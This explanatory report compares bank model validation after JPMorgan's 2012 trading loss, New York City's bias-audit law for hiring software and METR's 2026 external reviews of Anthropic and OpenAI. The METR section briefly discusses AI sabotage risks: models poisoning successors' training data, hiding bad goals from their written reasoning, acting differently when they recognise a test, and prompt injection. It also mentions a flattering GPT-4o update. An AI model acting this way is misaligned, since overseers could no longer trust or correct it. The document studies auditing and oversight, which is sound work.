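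The January guidance also suggests that the hospital assistant's marking of urgent messages is the feature most likely to need review. The assistant marks messages such as the one from the patient with a swollen calf after knee surgery, which can be a sign of a dangerous blood clot. Software that looks for life-threatening conditions and alerts a health professional is on the FDA's list of devices. Drafting a reply for a nurse to correct resembles some of the tasks that the FDA now leaves alone. The vendor could have to seek clearance for the urgent marking even if the drafting tool is exempt, and it should ask the FDA before the hospital starts to depend on the marking.

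## Bank model validation and JPMorgan's 2012 trading loss

American banks answer to outside examiners, as makers of medical products answer to the FDA, but supervisors have long expected large banks to check their own models first. Staff who did not build a model examine it before the bank relies on it, and they can restrict its use.

Model validation failed at JPMorgan Chase in January 2012, when the bank's validators approved a new trading-risk model that contained a spreadsheet error. One office's reported risk fell by half overnight, and by the end of the year its trades had lost about $6 billion.

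### What supervisors asked of banks in 2011

The standard at the time was SR 11-7, the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It defined a model broadly, as a method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. This definition covers both a formula that scores loan applicants and a program that estimates how much a trading desk could lose.

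The guidance covered harm from misused models as well as wrong ones. It gave banks several layers of control:

1. **Inventory.** The bank keeps a list of every model in use, in development or recently retired, with its purpose, its restrictions, the people responsible and the dates of validation.
2. **Validation.** People with no stake in the result examine the model before its first use and after any material change. The bank reviews each model at least once a year.
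3. **Limits on use.** If validators find significant faults, the bank rejects the model or allows it only under tight constraints until someone fixes them.
4. **Internal audit.** Auditors inside the bank check whether the inventory is complete, the validations are on time and the validators are objective. They do not repeat the validators' work.
5. **Outside examination.** Federal examiners assess how well the bank manages all this.

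The principle behind these layers is "effective challenge", meaning criticism by informed and objective people who can get a model changed. The Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. OpenAI's testers in April 2025 had the competence to sense that something was wrong with the GPT-4o update, but not enough influence to stop its release.

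### What a validator examines that a test suite does not

A validator asks whether the test cases and the system itself suit the job. When the hospital's vendor reduced how much of each patient record its assistant read, the assistant still passed on all 400 test messages. A validator would have asked what the change assumed. It assumed that everything important is in the first part of a record, which is easy to check against a few long records.

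Validators also examine overrides, which are cases where people ignore, alter or reverse a model's output. The 2011 guidance advised banks to record the reasons for overrides and track whether they improved results, because frequent or successful overrides suggest that the model needs rebuilding. In the hospital, each draft that a nurse rewrites is an override. If nurses rewrite most drafts about medication, this suggests a problem with those drafts that the vendor's pass rate does not measure.

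A full validation involves assessing the model's design and the evidence for it, monitoring the model in use, and comparing its estimates with actual outcomes. Banks are supposed to do this for models they buy, too. If a vendor keeps its code secret, the bank has to rely more on varying the inputs and comparing the outputs with those of other models.

The guidance also warned that people who use models tend to challenge results that hurt them and accept results that help them, so a bank needs criticism from outside the business that uses the model. This problem soon appeared at JPMorgan.

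### A new risk model in January 2012

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested about $350 billion in deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its traders in London also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the perceived risk that companies will default on their debts. The portfolio's net size tripled in the first quarter of 2012, from $51 billion to $157 billion, according to a March 2013 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Other traders called the man behind the biggest positions the "London Whale".

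The bank limited such trading partly by value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only one trading day in 20. In mid-January the office exceeded its VaR limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its own limit of $125 million for four days. Senior executives, including chief executive Jamie Dimon, agreed to raise the bank's limit temporarily to $140 million. The office had told them that a better model was coming and would lower the VaR.

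When the new model came into use on January 27, the office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders had not reduced their positions.

Most of what we know about the model comes from a task force of JPMorgan managers, who reported in January 2013. According to JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a board committee with its own lawyers and expert adviser agreed with the substance of their findings. But the task force was judging its own superiors. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, pointed out that the task force described its views on Dimon as "consistent with the conclusions he himself has reached". The Senate investigators were independent of the bank and could draw on internal emails and recordings. The task force is most convincing on the technical faults, where it criticised the bank's own staff in detail.

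### The calculation

The modeller had never built a VaR model before and reported to the traders' side of the business. The model ran on Excel spreadsheets, and staff had to copy and paste data from one to the next.

One step in the spreadsheet measured how much a rate had changed. The modeller meant to subtract the old rate from the new one and divide by their average, but the spreadsheet divided by their sum. The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the error halved every measured change. For a rise from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet would give 4.8 percent (10 divided by 210) instead of 9.5 percent (10 divided by 105).

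The task force concluded that the spreadsheet error probably halved the measured volatility and lowered the VaR. It could not establish how much the error lowered the VaR, because it may not have affected every instrument and other parts of the calculation may have offset it. The reported VaR also fell by half, but we cannot attribute the whole drop to the error, because the modeller and the traders thought the old model exaggerated the risk and had designed the new one to give lower figures.

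Back-testing, which compares a model's forecasts with actual results, can expose an error like this. Suppose daily gains and losses follow a bell curve and a model estimates their volatility at half its true level. Losses will then exceed the reported VaR about one day in five instead of one in 20. Over 60 trading days, that means about 12 such losses instead of about three.

That works only if the results are accurate. Senate investigators found that the traders had valued their positions too favourably during the quarter, which hid part of the losses. JPMorgan later restated its first-quarter earnings. The test of Epic's sepsis model had a similar weakness because its reference answers were wrong.

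### The validation

JPMorgan's Model Review Group, which was independent of the Chief Investment Office, examined the new model before formally approving it at the end of January. The office was over its limit and pressed for a quick decision. The task force found some evidence that the group hurried as a result and may have become more willing to overlook problems it could see.

The reviewers did notice one of the problems, that the manual spreadsheets were prone to error, but they approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate the process. They had no good reason to believe that the office could do so in time, and nobody checked afterwards whether it had.

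The group also relied heavily on test results that the office had supplied. It did not compare the new model's figures with the old one's, because it reasoned that the new model was more sophisticated and therefore more accurate. Skipping this comparison was probably the worst mistake in the review. Running both models on the same positions would have shown a huge gap, and explaining the gap would have meant going through the calculation step by step.

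In SR 11-7, issued nine months earlier, the Federal Reserve and OCC had called user-built spreadsheets "particularly prone to model risk", recommended testing old and new versions in parallel, and advised that temporary exceptions come with deadlines and limits on use. The guidance had therefore anticipated the validators' mistakes. JPMorgan had set up independent validation but had not done enough of the work it required.

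### The authority to stop trading

Correcting the spreadsheet might not have prevented the loss. The portfolio had other limits, and the office broke those too. Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012, though the count probably includes many that continued from one day to the next. By mid-April the office had exceeded one limit, on sensitivity to changes in credit spreads, by more than 1,000 percent. Risk managers considered that measure outdated, and trading continued.

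Early in 2012, another of the bank's models estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, but a risk manager in the office dismissed the result as "garbage". The estimate was for a very bad year rather than the most likely one, so its closeness to the eventual loss is partly luck. But it was roughly a hundred times the reported daily VaR, and that deserved an investigation even allowing for the longer period and more extreme scenario.

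At each breach, somebody could have made the traders cut their positions. Instead, the bank raised the value-at-risk (VaR) limit, replaced the VaR model or let the breach continue. If the VaR had stayed at $132 million, executives might have raised the limit again. A limit works as an automated gate only if breaking it has a consequence that the people who broke it cannot remove.

On March 23, the office's head, Ina Drew, told the traders to stop trading. By then the positions were so large that the bank could not sell them without heavy losses. Newspapers reported on the trades in early April, and the bank disclosed its first $2 billion of losses on May 10. It also went back to the old VaR model, which raised the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

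Senate investigators criticised the OCC, the bank's outside examiner, for not following up when JPMorgan's routine reports mentioned both the January breach and the new model. They also found that the bank had withheld or delayed other information about the portfolio.

JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (July 2012) called the Chief Investment Office's judgement, execution and escalation poor. The later remedies dealt largely with authority. According to JPMorgan Chase, the board's risk committee was to receive regular reports on model approvals and on how the bank responded to significant breaches. Managers could no longer hire or fire the chief risk officer without the committee's agreement. The board cut Dimon's pay from $23 million for 2011 to $11.5 million for 2012. The bank also accepted formal orders from the Federal Reserve and the OCC to fix the problems.

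### The guidance in force in 2026

SR 11-7 no longer applies. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced it. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the third main federal bank supervisor, issued the same text. Effective challenge remains, but much of the rest is looser:

| Subject | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to follow the guidance | Supervisors expected every bank to conform, in proportion to its use of models | Brings no supervisory criticism in itself, though unsafe practices and breaches of law still can |
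| Banks concerned | All banks under the two agencies | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Spreadsheets | A particular source of model risk | Simple arithmetic in a spreadsheet is not a model |
| Use before validation | Allowed if validation is not feasible, or as a temporary exception, with other controls | An urgent business need can also justify it, with attention to limits and controls |
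| Routine review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Who validates | Generally people who neither built nor use the model | Rigour of the review matters more than the organisation chart |

Two of these changes are directly relevant to the JPMorgan case. A VaR model uses statistical theory, so it would still count as a model today. But the error was a division inside a spreadsheet, and a bank might treat such a sheet as simple arithmetic outside the guidance. The Chief Investment Office could also have described its position in January 2012 as an urgent business need. The Federal Reserve advises closer monitoring or limits on use in such cases, but JPMorgan's validators had also attached a condition, and nobody enforced it.

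The looser wording has a reasonable purpose. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), which represents banks, supported the principles of the old guidance but complained that agencies interpreted and applied it inconsistently, which made AI harder to adopt. Small banks had particular trouble. In 2025 the OCC had to clarify that its guidance did not require them to validate their models every year, according to a footnote in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The emphasis on rigour over structure also fits what happened at JPMorgan, where a separate validation group did too little checking.

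### How supervisors treat generative AI and agents

The April guidance covers conventional statistical models and AI, but it leaves out generative AI and agents because they are new and changing quickly. Banks have to decide for themselves what controls those systems need. The OCC said the agencies planned to ask for public comment on them.

Stanley (2026) argued in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks still had to manage the risks. By June, examiners were asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, the state regulators' umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers that state examiners may use. States supervise about 79 percent of American banks, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

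The OCC followed on November 4 with a framework for its own examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new term for AI in general and does not imply that a system outperforms people. The OCC suggests that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, however advanced the technology is. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. By the same logic, the hospital's assistant would need much stronger controls to change prescriptions than to draft replies.

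Morrison Foerster's law-firm summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), describes what examiners may look for. A bank might keep a complete inventory of its systems, record what each one may and may not do, and name the people who can approve each system at set stages. It could require a person to approve each action before it takes effect, or have the system monitored by someone who can intervene in practice. Much of this resembles SR 11-7, adapted for systems that can change often and give different answers to the same question.

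The framework creates no enforceable standards for banks, and examiners are not supposed to treat AI as a separate category of risk. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools for checking that these systems operate safely. But those tools help only if examiners can press banks on what they find. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks formally, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

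### Copying the structure in AI companies

An AI developer could set up a similar unit, with staff who do not train the models and who can delay a release or restrict its use. At OpenAI in April 2025, such a unit could have turned the testers' unease into a formal finding that a named executive would have had to accept or overrule in writing. It would also have had reason to examine the update closely before any tester complained, because adding users' thumbs-up ratings to the training rewards was a material change.

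JPMorgan's experience suggests that such a unit should be most suspicious when a new measurement solves a problem for the people who proposed it. Suppose the hospital's vendor keeps failing its own release tests and replaces the grader with one that finds half as many faults. The old grader may have raised too many false alarms, but before anyone uses the new pass rate, validators should run both graders on the same drafts and read the drafts on which the graders disagree.

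Cost is a serious objection for small companies. A vendor with 30 employees can hardly keep a separate team of experts, and an outsider would need time to learn how the product works. Requiring full validation for every change would also delay urgent repairs as well as risky updates. Banks partly solve both problems by matching the depth of a review to the stakes. An AI company could reserve full validation for new models, new training rewards and new powers to act, and use automated tests for minor changes. Someone outside the product team would then need to decide which changes are minor.

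AI companies face a harder problem because they often lack a clear outcome to check against. A bank can compare each day's value-at-risk estimate with that day's profit or loss, if traders value their positions honestly. An AI developer has no comparable daily figure for flattery or bad advice, and many users never discover that an answer was wrong. The developer's validators would have to rely more on judgement, which an impatient executive can dismiss more easily.

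Validators inside a company also depend on it for their pay and promotion. The Federal Reserve and OCC advised tying validators' rewards to the quality of their reviews. Validators can get more protection from the product team by reporting to a board committee, which some AI developers have. But JPMorgan's board had a risk committee throughout, and a committee cannot act on breaches that nobody reports to it. Banks at least have examiners with legal powers in addition to their internal validators, though those examiners missed the warning signs in 2012.

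JPMorgan's loss is one famous failure. The public rarely hears when validators stop a bad model, so we cannot tell from this episode how often the arrangement works. The 2011 guidance suggested evidence that a company could collect itself, namely actual cases in which validation led it to change a model or how it was used. An AI developer could publish how many releases its validators had delayed, restricted or altered. If one release in ten had a fault that warranted such action, validators who caught every fault would have only about a 12 percent chance of going 20 releases without intervening.

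## New York City's audit law for hiring software

New York City took a different approach from the bank supervisors. Under its Local Law 144, employers that use software to screen job applicants must have an outsider audit it for bias every year and must publish a summary of the results. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, call New York the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial software.

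### Which software the law covers

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to programs that use machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a simple output about a candidate, such as a score or a recommendation. The output must also "substantially assist or replace" someone's judgement in hiring or promotion. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined that phrase in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The law covers a program only if the employer does at least one of these things:

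- relies on the output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's decision

Suppose two companies buy the same program and combine its score with an interviewer's rating. One gives the score 60 percent of the weight and the other gives it 40 percent. Only the first company needs an audit, and applicants cannot know the weights.

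A covered employer may not use the program unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website. At least 10 business days before using the program, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the program and what the program assesses. Candidates can ask for another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

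### The impact ratio

The main measure the audit has to report is the impact ratio, which is the share of a group that the program selects divided by the share for the most selected group. If the program selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 divided by 0.40, or 0.75. The auditor calculates these ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Asian women.

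American enforcement agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 does not adopt this rule of thumb, known as the "four-fifths rule," or any other pass mark. DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that the law requires no specific action after a bad result, so the employer in the example could publish its ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool.

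One worked example in DCWP's rule involves a program that scores applicants for "culture fit". Three of 12 Asian women scored above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men, so the women's rate was 0.33 times the men's. The example includes no recommendation that the employer act on this result.

Ratios for small groups are also unstable. In another of the rule's examples, the program selected 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. Auditors may therefore leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, though they must still report its size and selection rate. This is statistically reasonable, but it makes the audits least informative about the smallest minorities. Wright and colleagues found that reports omitted 20 percent of ratios for this reason, mostly for indigenous groups.

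### What the ratio leaves out

A program that chose applicants by lottery would have impact ratios close to 1 for every large group, but it would not help an employer find people who can do the job. A ratio of 0.75 may reflect a skill that the job needs and that fewer applicants in one group have. The law does not require anyone to check whether high scorers do better at the work, which is necessary to tell whether the program measures such a skill. A commenter in DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* objected that the audit "equates bias with score or categorization differences by group".

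Local Law 144 also doesn't require audits to compare applicants by disability or age. In 2023 the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) settled its first case of algorithmic hiring bias, which concerned software that automatically rejected older applicants.

Missing data is a problem even for the groups the law covers. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. In 83 percent of them, the auditor did not know the sex or race of some applicants. Suppose a program selects 400 of 1,000 men and 360 of 1,000 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.90. Another 500 applicants did not give their sex. If all 500 were women and all were rejected, the true rate for women would be 24 percent (360 of 1,500), and the ratio would be 0.60.

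In that worst case, 70 percent of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could test this way might really be below 0.8. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28 percent. These percentages are limits on what could be true, not estimates of how many programs discriminate, but they show that readers can conclude little from some of the published ratios.

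The ratio may also have little to do with how recruiters use a score. For programs that score applicants, the auditor compares how many people in each group score above the median. Many recruiters interview only the top few. In this invented example, 200 people apply and the employer interviews the 20 with the highest scores:

| | Applicants | Above the median | Impact ratio in the audit | Interviewed | Ratio for interviews |
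|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 52 | 1.00 | 15 | 1.00 |
| Women | 100 | 48 | 0.92 | 5 | 0.33 |

The audit would report 0.92, although men were three times as likely to get an interview.

### The search for audits at 391 employers

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for signs of compliance. The students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and job listings. After checking the students' findings and writing to the employers, the researchers had found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both. Most of the sampled employers had hired Cornell University graduates, so the figures may not hold for shops or warehouses.

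The students found no published audit for about 95 percent of these employers, but the study can't show that those employers were breaking the law. An employer without a published audit may not use such software, or may have decided that its software falls outside the definition. It may not have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have an audit that it is hiding or that it posted where the students could not find it. Some employers send notices only to people who apply, and the students did not apply. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a breach.

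Nobody knows how many employers the law covers. If only 18 of the 391 employers used covered software, all of them had published an audit, but if 180 did, only a tenth had. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and no outsider could check whether they were right.

The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 ratios below 0.8. In a larger, later collection of audits, Gerchick and colleagues found that 53 percent had at least one ratio below 0.8. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because each report contains many ratios. The 386 ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 each. If every ratio had a 2.3 percent chance (nine in 386) of falling below 0.8, independently of the rest, about half of the reports would contain at least one ratio below 0.8.

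There is better evidence that employers hold back bad results. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of covered software and then declined to publish it. They also said that many, perhaps most, of the programs on the market have ratios below four-fifths. One employer took down a report that showed low ratios in two demographic areas. The employer did not answer when Wright and colleagues asked about the removal, and may have stopped using the software in New York.

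### The state checks the city's work

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DCWP had examined 32 companies with published bias audits and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same material and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results.

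Nobody has ruled on whether the 17 were breaches, and one company may account for several. If all 17 were, DCWP's review missed at least 16 of them. DCWP had access to technical experts in another city office and a formal workbook for such reviews, but used neither for these decisions. Both reviews also started from companies whose audits researchers had already found, so they could not show how many employers had skipped the audit.

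DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find those employers, and it received very few. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, and 75 percent of their calls about hiring software never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that DCWP said it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But DCWP would see little evidence if most complaints never reached it, and applicants are unlikely to complain if the employer never tells them that a program scored them.

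Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells audits under this law and therefore has an interest in stricter enforcement. By their account, DCWP accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better records, more use of the city's technical experts and checks on whether employers renew their audits each year. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up ways of finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. The promised changes should improve how DCWP handles the cases that reach it, but they do much less about employers that publish nothing.

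The rules have hardly changed. In August 2026, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page still directed employers to the rule and the answers from 2023. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such software affects the city's own employees but does not change the audit duty. But DCWP has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) tells businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general. That enforcement may eventually extend to hiring software.

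### Who hires the auditor and supplies the data

Even with better enforcement, the employer would still control much of the audit. The employer decides whether the law applies, and then it or its software vendor chooses and pays the auditor. DCWP's rule excludes auditors who helped to build or sell the program, who work for the employer or vendor, or who have a financial interest in either. But DCWP does not approve auditors, and a client who dislikes a result can hire a different auditor the next year.

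Evidence from pollution audits suggests that it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. Wright and colleagues cite research in which firms and the auditors they hired reported false pollution data. One of the studies, by Duflo and colleagues (2013), was an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some readings checked again, the auditors reported more truthfully and the plants cut their pollution. New York could assign bias auditors in the same way and charge employers a standard fee.

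The employer and vendor also supply the data. An employer can rely on an audit that pools its applicants with those of other companies, as long as it contributes its own data. Suppose an employer selected 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's was 0.50. The vendor pools them with 10,000 applicants from other companies, half of them women, for whom the ratio was 0.95. The pooled ratio is 0.94, which hides the employer's own ratio.

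If there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data, for which DCWP sets no requirements. Gerchick and colleagues found audits based on scores from a random number generator. Random scores, like a lottery, tend to produce good ratios, but those ratios provide no evidence about the program being audited.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to gain access to the program, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers and their auditors usually can't see the vendor's training data or the program's inner workings, so they can count who was selected but often can't find out why. Access is also an issue for auditors of AI laboratories, such as METR in its 2026 reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI.

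### Whether a weak audit is better than none

Manheim, Martin and colleagues argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (2025) that audits of AI without credible standards can do harm. A company can present a weak check as proof of safety, which the researchers call safety-washing. It can also use an audit to find and patch individual faults without fixing the underlying problem or telling the public about it. Competing standards also make it hard to know which audits to trust.

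One vendor audited under New York City's law wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. In another set of reports, an auditor declared that programs had "passed" even though it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published report in which that auditor had failed a program.

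Manheim and colleagues insist that an audit must be able to produce an unfavorable result, but they do not think every audit needs a pass mark. A financial audit is still successful if it finds that a company owes more than it owns. By that reasoning, Local Law 144's lack of a pass mark is a smaller defect than how easily an employer can keep a bad result private.

They propose a standing board that sets and updates standards for AI audits, as similar bodies do in accounting, with regulators, companies and the affected public all taking part. Hiring audits would benefit from one. The impact ratio cannot exceed 1, because the auditor divides by the highest rate, yet 54 percent of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined contained a ratio above 1. Auditors had interpreted the comparison group in different ways. A board could define that group, specify how to treat missing data, and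 require auditors to test the cut-off scores that employers actually use.

However, a board could not make an employer admit that it uses covered software. The city would have to change the law to do that. Wright and colleagues propose covering any program that scores or ranks applicants, whatever weight the employer claims to give it. They also want a central public collection of audits, as do Gerchick and colleagues. This would make missing and altered reports much easier to notice.

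One argument for keeping even a narrow audit is that researchers could expose the random test data and impossible ratios only because employers had to publish something. Another is that the requirement can change employers' behaviour before anyone enforces it. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York, and Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* describes others that grew wary of it. It is unclear whether this reduces discrimination, since the people who replace the software may also be biased and nobody audits them.

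The harm the audits do depends on who believes them. Job seekers are probably not misled often, because even trained students struggled to find the reports. An employer choosing software is more likely to read a vendor's claims and believe them. This risk is a good reason to forbid claims that the audit cannot support, but a weak reason to abolish the audit.

### Discrimination law applies whatever the audit finds

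Publishing a ratio of 0.75 may satisfy Local Law 144, but it does not make the selection lawful. The New York City Council wrote into the law that it does not limit anyone's right to sue or the powers of the city's Commission on Human Rights, which handles discrimination claims. The audit covers only sex and race, and a deaf applicant whom a video interview program marked down for unclear speech could still bring a claim even if the ratio were 0.95.

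Other states have put more weight on the outcome. In Illinois, using AI in employment decisions has itself been a civil rights violation since January 2026 if it has the effect of discriminating against a protected group (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). Connecticut's SB5, which takes effect for hiring software in October 2027, requires notices but no audits. An employer there cannot defend itself by blaming the software, though a court may consider its efforts to test for bias.

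Connecticut's approach gives employers a reason to test thoroughly, because good testing may help them in court. Local Law 144 can have the opposite effect. An employer that publishes a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue. If it hides the ratio, it risks a fine, but the agency may never notice. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day, and note that a discrimination case can cost far more. Lawyers may therefore advise a client to keep a bad audit private. The city could weaken the incentive to hide results by requiring auditors to send every completed audit directly to DCWP.

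## METR's reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Employers in New York choose their own bias auditors and supply the data. Leading AI companies also choose their own examiners, but in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI let outsiders see far more than a table of selection rates. Most of these outsiders came from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models.

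METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and six days at OpenAI investigating an incident. Both companies shared confidential evidence and kept the right to remove it from what METR published.

### What an auditor can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) explains how an auditor's access limits what an audit can find. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access adds the weights and the model's internal activity. The auditor can then search more efficiently for inputs that defeat the safeguards, or retrain the model to see what it can do without them. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access, which covers the developer's documents, training data, internal test results and staff.

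Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the model behind the hospital's assistant gives dangerous advice about doses. With black-box access, the auditor can ask the model many dosing questions, but it may behave differently if it recognises a test. With white-box access, the auditor can check whether the model's caution disappears after a little retraining. The auditor would need organisational access to learn that the developer had already found the problem and released the model anyway.

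An auditor can have one kind of access without the others. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR saw internal records at Anthropic and interviewed researchers, but neither requested nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. Not trying them was reasonable in a study of how fast research was moving, but would have been a serious gap in a study of how the models behave.

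In their January 2026 paper on frontier auditing, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify:

1. The auditor examines particular systems for a limited time and relies heavily on information from the company.
2. The auditor also examines the organisation, sees more confidential material and takes less on trust.
3. The auditor has enough access and independent evidence to depend much less on the company's good faith.
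4. Verification is continuous and should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. METR's work inside Anthropic was closer to the second level than the first, but well short of the fourth because Anthropic could decline individual requests.

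### Reviews of written risk reports

In a 2025 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. The company considered nine ways this could happen, including a model poisoning its successors' training data.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the complete report, a critical review by one of its teams, and sample data from its tests. METR also interviewed key employees and asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions.

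METR agreed that the risk was low but criticised parts of the argument. For example, Anthropic had treated Opus 4's vulnerability to prompt injection as a sign that it could not carry out complex plans. METR considered this very weak evidence, because a model can be both capable and easy to trick. METR also thought Opus 4 could in theory pursue bad goals without mentioning them in its written reasoning, where Anthropic's staff might otherwise notice them.

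Automated tests cannot settle disputes like these, because a person has to judge what a count of how often malicious prompts succeed against a model implies about sabotage. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor issues and six significant ones, while the published version lists nine minor and three significant. Anthropic had by then addressed many of the original issues in its report, so the two final documents show only part of what the review achieved.

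Anthropic also asked METR to assess its redactions to the public report. METR found them fairly small, clearly marked and justified. But METR acknowledged that its methods at the time would not have been robust to a developer trying to game the review.

METR was much more critical of Anthropic's next report on automated research, from February 2026. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey about using the model, and METR found problems with the survey's sample size, questions and framing. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

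Anthropic published another risk report in August. On October 20, METR released a review of the report's section on misalignment in high-stakes settings. An evaluator who reads only a company's written argument can find a weak inference or a missing step, but is much less likely to find a wrong figure or unfavourable evidence the company left out.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR reviewed the August report's section on automated research and had access to a private version of the report and extensive internal data. It did this review alongside a wider study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff. The team held about 15 interviews with Anthropic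 employees and studied data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

Anthropic gave METR the scores of its unreleased models and the dates when most employees could start using them. This information matters because a model can speed up a company's research before the public knows the model exists. In January 2025, METR argued that testing before public release is an inadequate way to manage risk, because a model can already be dangerous inside the company. An automated check at release comes too late to prevent that.

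The interviews helped METR work out what might explain the figures. One researcher said colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.

In informal polls on Slack, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. Brinsa reports that METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the employees were right, the company as a whole would not speed up by the same factor. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and many experiments lead nowhere.

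### About twice as fast

METR compared the rate at which Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. It mainly used AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Basis of the estimate | Rate compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
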